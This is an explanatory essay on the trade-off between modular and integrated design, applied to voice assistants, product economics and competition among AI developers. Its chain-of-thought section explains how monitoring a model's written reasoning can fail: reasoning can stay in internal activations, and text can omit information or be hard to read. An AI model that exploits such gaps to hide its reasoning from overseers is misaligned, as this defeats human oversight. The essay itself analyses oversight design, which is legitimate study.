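# The performance cost of modular design and the competitive pressure on inspectable AI systems

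## What modular design costs and what it buys

Modular design means building a system from parts that each do a distinct job and connect only through fixed interfaces, which are agreed forms for passing signals, data or material, such as a plug and socket, a file format or a bolt pattern. In an integral design, the parts share jobs and engineers tune them to one another, so changing one means changing others. Most products fall between the two. Modular systems are usually easier to check, repair and upgrade part by part, but they often perform worse or cost more than integral ones. Some firms choose modularity despite these drawbacks, while others face enforced modularity, where a law, a customer, a standard or the company's own binding rule requires it.

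AI developers often face the same choice between modular and integrated design. A modular system tends to produce intermediate results that a person can read. A developer that keeps this design while its rivals drop it may end up with a slower or more expensive product than theirs. How much this disadvantage matters depends on its size and type.

### A voice assistant built two ways

Companies have built both modular and integral voice assistants. In the modular version, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's audio, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound. Speech engineers call this chain a cascade. It is an example of an AI pipeline, an AI system made of separate stages whose intermediate outputs people can read and test. The integral version is an end-to-end model, a single trained network that turns raw input into final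 output, in this case sound into sound, with no required readable stage in between. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade of three models, and the later Advanced Voice Mode handled audio input and output within a single model.

The cascade lets its owner inspect two intermediate outputs, the transcript and the language model's reply. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for outside developers, still recommends it where each stage has to be visible or replaceable. A developer can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, and hold back the speech until the workflow has reached an approved answer. Testing is also simple in outline. The developer gives the recogniser recordings with known transcripts, the language model typed questions, and the synthesiser written sentences. If a better recogniser comes out, the developer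 can install it without changing the other two stages. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists this replaceability among the strengths of the cascade, which most practical spoken dialogue systems still use.

However, *ChipChat* (2025) identifies three problems with handoffs between stages: transcripts leave out characteristics of the speech, waiting for each stage to finish adds delay, and later stages inherit earlier errors.

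Take tone of voice first. "Fine", said cheerfully, and "fine", said through clenched teeth, reach the language model as the same four letters. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives this loss an exact form. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the correct answer to some task. The "acoustic surplus" of the task is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the recogniser computes the transcript from the audio and nothing else, the surplus cannot fall below zero. For a question of fact it is close to zero, because the words hold everything the answer depends on. For detecting sarcasm it is not. *AzeroS* (2026) reports a pattern of this sort, with cascades ahead of most end-to-end models on spoken content and end-to-end models ahead on emotion and tone,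 although information in the audio is no guarantee that a model makes use of it.

A cascade loses time because its stages run in sequence. People answer one another in well under a second, and a cascade that waits for a full transcript, then a full reply, then a full audio clip will take longer than that. Better engineering can remove part of this delay. ChipChat, for example, is a cascade whose stages stream their output to shorten the wait.

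Inherited errors are the most interesting of the three. In one of Billa's test questions, the word "mountie" was the clue that pointed to Canada. The recogniser produced "Amante" instead, and without the clue the language model answered New York City rather than Toronto. Anyone who reads the transcript can see which stage failed. But Ultravox, an end-to-end speech model that Billa paired with a cascade containing the same language model, made the same mistake and gave the same wrong answer. So merging the stages does not by itself prevent the error, and it makes the error harder to find. To see what happens inside such models, Billa had to project their internal states onto the model's vocabulary, layer by layer, and found the words of a literal transcript. Both designs had this intermediate step, but a person could read it without special tools only in the cascade.

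### Why separation costs performance

The standard account of the trade-off comes from the study of physical products. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, defined a product's architecture as the arrangement of its functions, the mapping from those functions to physical components, and the specification of the interfaces between components. An architecture is modular if each function maps to exactly one component and the interfaces are de-coupled. It is integral if either condition fails. Two components are coupled when changing one requires changing the other for the product to work.

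Ulrich's running example is a cargo trailer. In the modular trailer, a box keeps off the weather, a hitch connects to the vehicle, a fairing cuts drag, a bed carries the load, springs suspend the trailer and wheels pass the load to the road. The integral trailer has an upper and a lower half with slots cut into them, and the strip of material between two slots acts as a leaf spring, so the shell that keeps the rain off is also part of the suspension. Ulrich counted the types of component needed to offer 108 variants of the trailer, with different hitches, load ratings and so on. The modular design needs 12 and the integral one 73.

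Ulrich weighs that advantage against a loss of performance, which he explains by distinguishing local from global characteristics. A tail lamp's brightness is local because it depends only on the lamp, so a specialist can refine the lamp in isolation. Fuel consumption is global because it depends on mass, and every component adds mass. Ulrich claims that only an integral architecture can optimise a global characteristic, and he gives several mechanisms.

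Modular design can reduce performance when it limits each component to one function, because this rules out function sharing. A conventional motorcycle has a steel frame plus an engine and transmission. The metal casing around the engine and transmission is already stiff, so on some high-performance motorcycles designers use it as the frame to save the weight of a separate one. Modularity also limits nesting, or packing components into the least possible space. A car's wheel, suspension, fender and brakes fit together so tightly that a slight change to the wheel cover can force substantial changes to the brake disc. Making these parts independent would require leaving room between them. De-coupled interfaces can also take extra mass and space, and a standard interface adds more because it has to suit uses that a particular product will never have.

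In the voice assistant, delay is a global characteristic because every stage adds to it, while accuracy on a regional accent is mostly local to the recogniser. Function sharing would mean recognising speech and reasoning about it in the same network. Such a system could in principle use information about Canada to choose "mountie" over "Amante", whereas a separate recogniser has to guess without information about the question's purpose. Ultravox has an integral design but made the same mistake, so such a design makes function sharing possible but does not guarantee it.

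Ulrich pointed out that standard components generally perform better for their cost than one-off designs, because the supplier has had years to learn. He even judged that in most cases the simpler management of a modular project far outweighs the loss in system performance. That is a strong claim, but his conceptual paper argues from examples and offers no measurements to support it. The mechanisms it describes are convincing, but they don't show how large the performance loss is in any given product.

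### The price of modularity

The loss takes two forms. The price of modularity is either the performance lost at equal cost or the cost added at equal performance, compared in both cases with the best integral design. If $P_I(c)$ and $P_M(c)$ are the best performance that integral and modular designs reach at cost $c$, and $C_I(p)$ and $C_M(p)$ the lowest cost at which they reach performance $p$, then the price is

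$$P_I(c) - P_M(c) \quad\text{or}\quad C_M(p) - C_I(p).$$

Both expressions describe the same gap, but they can give quite different impressions. Where extra spending improves performance only slightly, a modular system that trails by one percentage point might need double the budget to catch up. In Ulrich's example of a standard power supply that delivers slightly more than a product needs, the penalty is a higher cost. The product works as well as it would with a custom part, but the buyer pays for unused capacity.

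On some tasks, a modular system cannot close the gap at any budget. If the transcript leaves out tone, a better language model cannot recover it, so $C_M(p)$ does not exist for any level of performance that depends on tone. The developer can add information to the interface, such as a label for the speaker's mood, but must then change the parts on both sides. A developer can also remove one boundary and keep another. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes a "semi-cascaded" assistant in which one model takes in audio and produces text, and a separate synthesiser turns that text into speech. The model has access to the speaker's tone, and the reply can still be read as text before it is spoken.

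A fair measure of the performance lost to modular design uses the same language model in both systems. Billa notes that comparing an end-to-end speech model with a cascade that contains a newer language model confuses the effect of the architecture with the effect of the language model's quality. Comparisons that use different language models can overstate or understate the loss, or even make the modular system appear to perform better.

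A fixed interface also rules out some later improvements, a loss that a comparison at one moment will miss. Earlier voice systems relied on a small separate model, the turn detector, to decide when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* that the large model could not start until the detector had decided. A detector that guessed too soon cut the user off, and one that guessed too late made the reply sluggish. Better detectors would have reduced these problems, but as long as the interface passed along only finished turns, no improvement to any part could have produced an assistant that listens while it speaks. OpenAI achieved that by taking the detector out of the audio path.

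Ulrich expected something like this, warning that standards can keep firms from adopting better component technology and that firms organised around a fixed set of parts may find it hard to rearrange them. *Two dimensions of product modularity and innovation* (Martinez Martin, de Leeuw and Haefliger, 2025) offers some statistical evidence from 101 research and development teams at a large automotive supplier. It measures standardisation, the use of standard components, separately from reconfigurability, the ease of recombining components into new products. Standardisation was associated with less innovation, whereas the paper's theory links reconfigurability with more. Merging the two into a single "modularity" score tended to cancel the effects, and the result was no longer significant. These are correlations within one company, so they cannot show that standards reduced innovation, but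 they suggest why earlier studies of modularity and innovation disagreed so much. Modularity also brings an opposing gain called option value, which is the value of being free to adopt a better version of a part later and to keep the old one if the new one fails.

### Replaceable, checkable, separately owned

Discussions of modularity often conflate three properties that don't always occur together. Replaceability is how cheaply a firm can change one part, or its supplier, without redesigning the rest. Verifiability is how well someone other than the builder can check that a part or a step does what it should. Separate ownership means that different firms make and sell the parts.

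Modular design lets a developer check what passes between parts, but not what happens inside them. A part can be easy to replace and still opaque. Ulrich's example is the tyre, which is highly integral inside yet fits any wheel of the right size. Similarly, a developer can swap a cascade's recogniser in an afternoon and compare its transcripts with the recordings, but can't tell from the cascade why the network turned "mountie" into "Amante". The language model in the middle is a greater worry, because the most consequential decisions happen there and the developer can see only its input and output text.

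Modular design does not determine who owns the parts. One company can build all three models in a chain, and Ulrich allowed for component suppliers inside or outside the firm. Integral designs can also span firms, as when an outside supplier shapes a part so closely to one customer's car that no other supplier's part would fit. GPT-Live combines both kinds of design. It did away with the turn detector, but it separates the model that handles the conversation from a "backend" that does the harder reasoning, and OpenAI lets developers connect a backend from any provider. The audio side is integral, while the backend is replaceable and may belong to a different firm. Whether anyone can check the backend's reasoning depends on what the backend records.

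### Chain of thought as a partial interface

A single model can also leave a readable record. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, which is text for their own use, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls it "a potential interface for safety oversight", a comparison that is only partly apt.

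The comparison is apt because of a constraint in the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading AI systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument. While a Transformer produces one word, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The later layers' results can reach the earlier layers only through the words the model has already written. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can hold must therefore pass through the text at some point, and the text serves as working memory. For hard enough tasks, the chain of thought is a bottleneck between one stretch of computation and the next, much as the transcript is between recogniser and language model.

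The resemblance is weaker in other respects. The interface between the trailer's box and its bed has a specification, which includes the positions of the bolt holes and the greatest force it must bear, and an inspector can reject a part that fails to meet it. The chain of thought has no such specification. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of the text that precedes them, and that text stays legible mainly because the model learned from human writing. Korbak and colleagues warn that more training of this kind could make the text drift away from ordinary language. They also warn that training the text directly to meet some standard might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Enforcing a bolt pattern carries no such risk. A developer also can't replace the component on one side of the text and keep the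 other, because the same network writes and reads it.

Above all, the record is incomplete. A model may do some of its reasoning in its internal activations and never write it down, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that the reasoning was harmless. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring the text can fail: the text omits the information, it contains the information in a form that others cannot easily understand, or it states the information clearly and the observer still predicts wrongly. Monitoring a cascade's transcript can fail in all of these ways too, but the language model in a cascade has only the transcript to work from, so whatever the transcript omits cannot affect the reply. A reasoning model's answer can still be affected by information missing from its chain of thought.

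How much a model can leave out of its chain of thought depends on how much it can compute without writing, and that amount is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Developers can counter this, for instance by running a smaller model that reasons at greater length, but doing so takes extra computing, which *Monitoring Monitorability* treats as a "monitorability tax".

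## Theory: when one firm should give up performance for separable parts

A firm that chooses modularity gives up performance or money now for benefits that may come later. The best-known method of valuing those benefits is in *Design Rules* (2000), a book by the Harvard business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark. They borrowed it from finance, where an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price. A firm with a modular product has a similar option to upgrade each part.

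### The value of a second try

Suppose a firm redesigns a whole product. Nobody knows beforehand how good the new version will be, so the model treats its value, measured against the current version, as a random draw $X$ from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, then, the redesign is no better than the product it would replace. But the firm doesn't have to sell it. If $X$ is positive the firm adopts the new version, and if $X$ is negative it keeps the old one and loses only the cost of trying. Before that cost, the expected gain is

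$$E[\max(X,0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of \$10m, one trial is worth about \$4m. A wider spread would make the trial worth more, because the firm profits from good surprises and discards bad ones.

If the firm divides the same product into four equal modules whose redesigns succeed or fail independently, the modules' variances add up to the variance of the whole, so each module has a standard deviation of \$5m (four variances of 25 make 100). One trial of one module is worth 0.40 × 5, or \$2m, and the four together are worth 0.40 × 10 × √4, or \$8m. The total uncertainty is the same as before, and the gain comes from being able to accept or reject each module's redesign separately. If a redesign produces a better engine but worse brakes, the integral firm must take both or neither, while the modular firm can keep the new engine and go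 back to its old brakes.

This firm should split the design only if lost performance, interface design and testing together cost no more than the \$4m difference. If the interfaces cost \$1m to design and the extra testing another \$1m, the firm should stay with the integral design whenever the modular one's weaker performance would reduce profit by more than \$2m.

Part of this argument does not depend on the bell curve. The economist Robert Merton proved in 1973 that a portfolio of options is worth at least as much as an option on the portfolio, because a firm that can accept or reject each part can also accept or reject all of them together. It therefore has every choice the integral firm has, and more. *The Valuation of Modular Projects* (Rodrigues and Armada, 2005) adds the condition that the overall distribution of value must stay the same after the split, which means the modular product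 must lose no performance. Ulrich's examples of function sharing and nesting are reasons to expect that it often will lose some, and the theorem does not show how much.

### Trials and interfaces cost money

A firm can also commission several competing redesigns and use the best. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, write $Q(k)$ for the expected best result of $k$ trials run in parallel. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and with the old version to fall back on, $Q(1)$ is 0.40, $Q(2)$ is 0.68, $Q(3)$ is 0.89 and $Q(4)$ is 1.05. Each further trial adds less than the one before, so at some point another trial costs more than it brings in. The net option value of module $i$ is what remains when the firm stops at the right number:

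$$\text{NOV}_i = \max_{k}\left\{\sigma_i\sqrt{n_i}\;Q(k) - C_i(n_i)\,k - Z_i\right\}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the module's share of the product's design tasks, and $\sigma_i$ is its technical potential, the standard deviation a redesign would have if the module made up the entire product. Multiplying $\sigma_i$ by $\sqrt{n_i}$ scales it down to the module's actual size (in the example, 10 × √¼ = 5). $C_i(n_i)$ is the cost of one trial for a module of that size, and $Z_i$ is the cost of the changes that a new version forces on other modules. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), the option value of the whole system is approximately the sum of these net values minus the cost of creating the modular architecture, and a positive result justifies the investment.

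The worked example assumed one free trial per part. Suppose a trial of the whole product costs \$3m and a trial of one module costs a quarter of that. The integral firm does best with a single trial, which nets about \$1m. The modular firm does best with four trials of every module, which net about \$2.2m per module and \$8.9m in all. The modular design's advantage grows from \$4m to nearly \$8m, so the \$4m ceiling holds only for a firm that runs only one trial per part. Splitting a product into modules and running repeated trials each make the other more valuable, which is how Baldwin and Clark got an advantage of 25 times or more in a thought experiment based on IBM's System/360 computers.

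The term $Z_i$ reduces a module's net value. Clark and Baldwin call a module hidden if its design decisions do not affect other modules, and visible if it contains rules that the designers of other modules must obey. Suppose one of the four modules is visible to the other three, and replacing it causes \$1m of rework in each. Its net value falls from \$2.2m to minus \$0.8m, so the firm should not replace it. In the voice assistant, the recogniser is mostly hidden, but the decision to pass plain text to the language model is a visible rule. The model therefore predicts that the recogniser will be replaced often and the text format will be kept for a long time.

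In *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, Cai and Sullivan identify what they call a potentially serious oversight in this part of the model. $Z_i$ counts only the modules that depend directly on the one the firm replaces, but changing those modules may force changes in others that depend on them. Their software traces these indirect changes by listing every consistent version of a design and the smallest set of changes that leads from one to another. Leaving out the indirect changes understates the cost of replacement, especially in products with long chains of dependent modules.

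The cost of the architecture limits how finely a firm should divide a product. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) subtracts both the cost of the new modules and the cost of the design rules, which usually rises with the number of modules. The firm in the example gains about $4√J million from one free trial of each of J equal modules. If the design rules cost $0.5m per module, the best number of modules is 16. If they cost $1m per module, four modules gain $8m and cost $4m, which is no better than leaving the product whole, and every other number is worse. An error of $0.5m per module in estimating the cost of the design rules can therefore determine whether the firm divides the product into 16 modules or leaves it whole.

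### Correlated outcomes and the missing sigma

Baldwin and Clark also assume that the modules succeed or fail independently. That is often untrue. If a speech company trains its new recogniser and its new synthesiser on the same recordings, and the recordings are bad, both will disappoint together. With a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of $J$ equal modules, and the uncertainty of the whole product held at $\sigma$, the value of one trial each becomes

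$$0.40\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}}.$$

For the firm with four modules and a total standard deviation of \$10m, this gives:

| Correlation between modules | Value of four separate options | Most the firm should pay for the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$8.0m | \$4.0m |
| 0.25 | \$6.0m | \$2.0m |
| 0.5 | \$5.0m | \$1.1m |
| 1 | \$4.0m | nothing |

Even a fairly weak correlation of 0.25 halves the budget. At perfect correlation, the modules are all good or all bad together, so selecting them separately gains nothing.

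Rodrigues and Armada's simulations at first seemed to show the opposite, with a project that the firm could split becoming more valuable as its modules became more correlated. This happened partly because they held the volatility of each module fixed, so greater correlation made the total more volatile, which makes any option worth more. Their firm could also choose between the modular and integral versions as it might choose between two rival products, and that choice is worth something even if the modular version works only with every module in place. They argued that this value should not be attributed to modularity and subtracted it. The remaining "net value of splitting" fell as the correlation rose and reached zero when the correlation was perfect, as Baldwin and Clark had said.

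In practice, the harder problem is estimating $\sigma$. Traders estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but an unbuilt recogniser has none, and Rodrigues and Armada identify estimating technical uncertainty as the main difficulty in applying the model to software. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (2001), Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues tried the model on a small indexing program. The computer scientist David Parnas had used the program in 1972 to compare two ways of dividing up code, and the option values were consistent with his conclusions. This agreement with an expert's judgement on a textbook example is encouraging, but it does not test the money values.

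Firms need such numbers. Cai and Sullivan began their work after talking to two engineers at a small company that depended on selling a stream of enhancements to one large customer. The engineers believed that restructuring the software would speed up every later enhancement. Their managers declined because they could see the revenue they would lose during the restructuring but had no clear model of the benefit. The option model describes the engineers' argument well, but it would not have settled the dispute without a credible $\sigma$.

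### Dividing a system in the wrong places

So far we have assumed that the firm knows where the natural boundaries of its product lie. Intel's engineers did not know this when they designed the Itanium processor in the 1990s. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) opens with this case. Separate groups designed separate pieces of the chip, and when the project's leaders first fitted the pieces together, the result was too big to manufacture economically. The pieces kept growing as the groups refined them. Intel solved this with a new manufacturing process. Then, when engineers sped up slow signals in one module, they upset the timing in others, and a single change could mean new work for several hundred people.

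Ethiraj and Levinthal built a simulation to measure how much such mistakes reduce performance. A design consists of 30 yes-or-no decisions, which fall into five true modules with many dependencies inside each module and a few between modules. Each decision contributes a random score between 0 and 1 that depends on its own setting and the settings of the decisions it interacts with. The design's performance is the average of these scores. The designers do not see the true structure. They divide the decisions into some number of equal modules and give each module to a team. In every period, each team considers changing one of its decisions and makes the change if it improves its own module's score.

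After 100 periods, averaged over 100 runs, firms that had guessed the true five modules scored 0.680, and firms that had kept everything in one module scored 0.663. Firms that had made every decision its own module stayed between 0.565 and 0.575, not far above the 0.5 that random settings would produce. Designs with three or six modules did about as well as those with five, so small errors did little harm.

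With too few modules, progress was slow because the firm tried one change per period instead of five, but nearly all of it was real because the firm judged each change by its effect on the whole. With too many modules, each team ignored its effects on neighbouring teams, those teams reacted, and performance went up and down without improving much. The undivided firms also kept improving, and by the thousandth period they had reached 0.685, slightly above the level where the five-module firms had settled.

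That late result exposes a weakness in the option model. In the worked example, the integral firm could only accept or reject a complete redesign, whereas in the simulation it changes one detail at a time and tests the whole product after each change. Real engineers do this too, so the comparison of \$8m with \$4m probably exaggerates the modular firm's advantage wherever whole-product tests are quick and cheap.

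Ethiraj and Levinthal also let firms copy modules from one another. When firms improved their products only by copying, too many modules did less damage than too few, because copying a large module brings in more unsuitable decisions along with the good ones. Ethiraj and Levinthal found it hard to name a real firm in that position. When firms both copied and made their own improvements, too many modules again did more damage. Each surplus module lowered performance by 0.0075 and each missing module by 0.0059. That difference is modest, and much of the gap between the extremes exists because a firm with five true modules can have 25 too many but only four too few. Still, it is reasonable to advise a firm that cannot see the structure of its product to lean towards integration.

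Dividing an activity on paper does not give a firm new options, either. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) proves a small theorem to this effect and illustrates it with an activity that helps one goal by 2 and harms two others by 1 each. A manager can describe this activity as two parts, one that only helps and one that only harms. If the firm must still run both parts together at the same intensity, the outcome is the same. Separation is worthwhile only if it makes possible a new choice, such as running the helpful part alone, and the firm gains more from that choice than it loses by separating the parts.

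### When buyers will pay for integration

The option model subtracts lost performance from the gains but does not explain how large the loss will be. In *Toward a General Modular Systems Theory and Its Application to Interfirm Product Modularity* (2000), the management scholar Melissa Schilling calls the source of this loss synergistic specificity. It is the degree to which a system works better because its components are specific to one another. It is high in a racing motorcycle whose engine casing serves as its frame and almost absent in a desk with a lamp on it.

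In Schilling's framework, synergistic specificity pulls a product towards integration, while differences in what suppliers are good at and what customers want pull it towards modularity. If all suppliers were equally capable and all buyers wanted the same thing, the freedom to mix components would be worth little. Fast technical change and strong competition make firms respond sooner to whichever force is stronger. The framework is close to a verbal version of the option model, since variety among the available parts plays much the same role as $\sigma$. However, it predicts only the direction of change and gives managers no common unit for comparing synergy with variety.

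In *Disruption, Disintegration and the Dissipation of Differentiability* (2002), Clayton Christensen, Matt Verlinden and George Westerman argue that integral designs win while products perform less well than buyers want, and modular designs win once products perform better than buyers need. While performance falls short, buyers pay for improvements, so a firm that gives up performance to use standard interfaces loses sales. Once performance is more than sufficient, buyers stop paying for more of it and begin to care about price, convenience and getting a product that fits their needs, which a firm can provide faster by recombining standard parts.

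The theory distinguishes the size of a performance gap from its effect on what buyers will pay. Suppose buyers pay more for performance up to a threshold $p^*$ but not beyond it, and let $P_I$ and $P_M$ be the performance of the integral and the modular product. While both products are below $p^*$, buyers pay less for the modular one by the full value of the gap $P_I - P_M$. Once $P_M$ has passed $p^*$, they pay the same for both. For example, suppose users of voice assistants stop noticing delay below 0.3 seconds. A cascade that takes one second will lose customers to an end-to-end model that takes half a second. If better chips later reduce the delays to 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, the cascade will still take twice as long, but users won't notice the difference.

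The theory predicts that modular products will enter at the bottom of a market and move up, because the least demanding buyers are satisfied first. Profit should then shift to the makers of whichever component is still not good enough. The movement can reverse if buyers find a new use for the product that needs more performance than modular designs can deliver.

The main criticism is that the threshold is hard to identify in advance. Buyers' refusal to pay for further improvements is some evidence that a product has reached it, but that refusal reflects how they use the product today. A product may also meet the threshold for one kind of performance and not another, as when a voice assistant is fast enough but still misses sarcasm. If analysts infer the threshold from whether modular products succeed, any result fits the theory, so it can't be tested. To make usable forecasts with it, they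 would need an independent measure of what buyers need, taken before the outcome is known.

### Letting other firms make the part

A firm may also want replaceable parts for a reason that has nothing to do with better versions. Its customers may fear being trapped.

Suppose a maker of industrial controls is considering a new chip. The chip would be worth \$100 to the buyer and costs \$40 to make, but the buyer must first spend \$30 per unit adapting its equipment. The buyer can't recover that money, and a chip company with no competitors can then charge the full \$100. The buyer foresees a \$30 loss and doesn't adopt the chip, so the chip company sells nothing. The company could promise low prices, but the buyer would have little reason to believe it.

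Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) that the chip company can solve the problem by letting a competitor make the chip. If it licenses the design to a second manufacturer for a fixed royalty of \$20 per chip, competition holds the price near \$60. The buyer gains \$10 after paying for the adaptation, and the chip company earns \$20 per chip instead of nothing. Andrea Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) had made a related argument about quality. Buyers care about things like prompt delivery that are hard to specify in a contract, and a monopolist is tempted to neglect them once the buyer has committed. A second source discourages this neglect because the buyer can go elsewhere.

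For this to work, the interface must be complete enough for another company to build a part that fits. The firm therefore loses some performance to modularity, but gains sales it would otherwise not have made. The size of this gain depends on how much buyers must invest before they can use the product and how little they trust the seller. It can be large even if $\sigma$ is zero and no better version of the part will ever exist.

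In *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (2003), Joseph Farrell and Philip Weiser took up the broader question of when a company that controls a platform, such as an operating system, gains from letting others make products that run on it. They start from the premise that a better or cheaper application makes the platform more valuable, and that the owner can collect that value by charging more for the platform. If users will pay \$80 for an operating system with the owner's own word processor, and an outsider offers a word processor worth \$15 more to them at the same price, the owner can charge \$95, so it has no reason to shut the outsider out. The owner should open its interfaces when outside variety is worth more than tight integration and close them otherwise, without a regulator telling it to. Farrell and Weiser call this principle "internalizing complementary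 efficiencies".

Their exceptions are as important as the rule:

- A regulator caps the price of the platform. The owner then cannot collect the extra \$15 there, and may exclude outsiders so as to overcharge for its own applications.
- The application could grow into a rival platform, or help one to get started.
- The owner uses sales of the add-on to charge heavy users more than light ones, as a printer company does with ink.
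- The application has uses without the platform, so control over it brings in profit from people who never buy the platform.
- The two sides cannot agree on how to share the gain, or outside developers hold back because they expect the owner to take it from them later.
- The owner misjudges its own interest.

Farrell and Weiser add that an owner may prefer to wait, since it can open a closed interface later more easily than it can close an open one. With this many exceptions, the rule is best treated as a starting presumption. A manager or regulator applying it must check whether any exception applies, and several depend on the owner's private expectations.

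Outside suppliers also help only if the product's parts depend little on one another. Press and Geipel (2010), in *Vanishing hands*, simulated an industry in two forms. In one, each firm makes all the parts of its product and judges a new part by how it works with the rest. In the other, independent makers improve their parts separately and then team up with makers of similar standing, without knowing in advance whose parts theirs will be joined to. The integrated firms achieved better quality when the parts depended strongly on one another, while the independent makers did better on nearly modular products. The independent makers produced a greater variety of products only if companies kept entering and leaving the industry. Without that turnover, the parts grew alike, and customers did not get the choice that people expect from open interfaces.

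### Parts that others can check

These theories account well for the value of being able to replace a part, but hardly at all for the value of being able to verify one. In the option model, the firm learns the true value of every trial, so it never installs a bad part by mistake. It also never has to convince anyone else that a part is good.

To drop that assumption from the worked example, suppose the firm decides on the basis of a test whose results have a correlation of $r$ with the true value of the redesign. The value of one trial then falls from $0.40\,\sigma$ to $0.40\,r\,\sigma$. If tests of single modules predict their contribution to the finished product with a correlation of only 0.5, the four options are worth \$4m instead of \$8m. An integral firm that tests its complete product accurately does just as well, so the modular firm should pay nothing for the split. The gains that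 Baldwin and Clark describe therefore require accurate tests of the parts.

Ethiraj and Levinthal's results support this. Among ten firms with the correct modules, copying raised performance far more when a firm could compare individual modules than when it knew only which firms performed well overall. They point out that personal computer processors and disk drives have separate markets, which reveal how good each part is, but the parts of the Windows operating system do not.

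In these cases, though, checking is valuable only because it helps a firm choose the better part. A customer, a regulator or a member of the public may have no part to exchange but still want to check a system, for example to find out whether it is dangerous. Second sourcing does not meet that need, because Shepard's buyer still cannot verify quality and is protected only by being able to leave. The option formula also omits harm to people outside the firm and the value of finding a fault that the firm would rather not look for. A chain of thought gives the developer no part to exchange, so its value in the option model would be zero, however much an observer could learn from it.

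## Theory: how rivals change that choice

A firm with rivals can lose more from modularity than the option model accounts for. If its modular product performs worse, some buyers will switch to rivals, and the firm has to guess whether those rivals will accept the same loss of performance. It may then give up a modular design it would have kept as a monopolist, even if every firm ends up worse off.

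### A game with two firms

Suppose two AI developers evenly split a market worth 100. Both sell checkable designs, whose intermediate steps a customer or auditor can read, and buyers who value checking pay each firm an extra 6. A firm that drops the checkable design loses the 6 but can offer a better or cheaper product, which takes 10 in sales from a rival that keeps the checkable design. If both firms drop it, neither has an advantage and they split the 100 evenly.

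| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps | 56 | 46 |
| Firm drops | 60 | 50 |

A firm earns 60 by dropping the design and 56 by keeping it if its rival keeps it. If the rival drops it, the firm earns 50 by dropping it and 46 by keeping it. Dropping it earns 4 more in either case, so both firms drop it. Each then earns 50 instead of the 56 it would earn if both kept the design, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

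An expected liability of 5 for dropping the design reverses the result. Dropping it now earns a firm 55 instead of 60 if the rival keeps the design, and 45 instead of 50 if the rival drops it. Keeping it earns 1 more in either case, so both firms keep it and neither pays the liability. Each earns 6 more than it did without the liability rule.

In general, let $g$ be the sales a firm takes by dropping the design, $v$ what buyers pay it for checking, and $L$ its expected liability for dropping. Each firm drops the design if

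$$g > v + L.$$

### Changing the terms

The size of $g$ depends on how much performance the modular design loses and how strongly sales follow performance. If the checkable product trails by five points and each point shifts 2 in sales, $g$ is 10. If each point shifts only 1, $g$ is 5, which is less than the 6 from buyers, so both firms keep the checkable design even without liability. Once buyers stop paying for more performance, $g$ is close to zero. If the better product takes the whole market, $g$ is 50, and the 6 from buyers and the liability of 5 make little difference.

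The payments for checking may also depend on the rival. Suppose a firm that alone keeps the design collects all 12 that buyers spend on checking. It then earns 52, compared with 50 if it drops the design too. But if the rival keeps the design, the firm still earns more by dropping it (60) than by keeping it (56). In the stable outcome, one firm drops the design and the other keeps it and serves a niche. If nobody pays for checking, the firms earn 50 each whether they both keep the design or both drop it, so they have no financial reason to agree to keep it, and any loss from dropping it falls on other people.

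The choice also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose each firm that drops the design adds an expected loss of 6 from accidents that damage the whole industry, split equally between the two firms. A firm that bore all 6 would keep the design, because dropping it gains only 4. But each firm bears only 3 of the loss it causes, so both drop the design and each ends up with 44.

Competition can instead raise investment in safety when each firm pays for its own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that buy access to a language model from one provider, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The provider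 may still invest too little, because its fees do not return the full value of its safety work. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the opposite case, in which one disaster ruins everyone and coming first matters a great deal. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, $1-e$ if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

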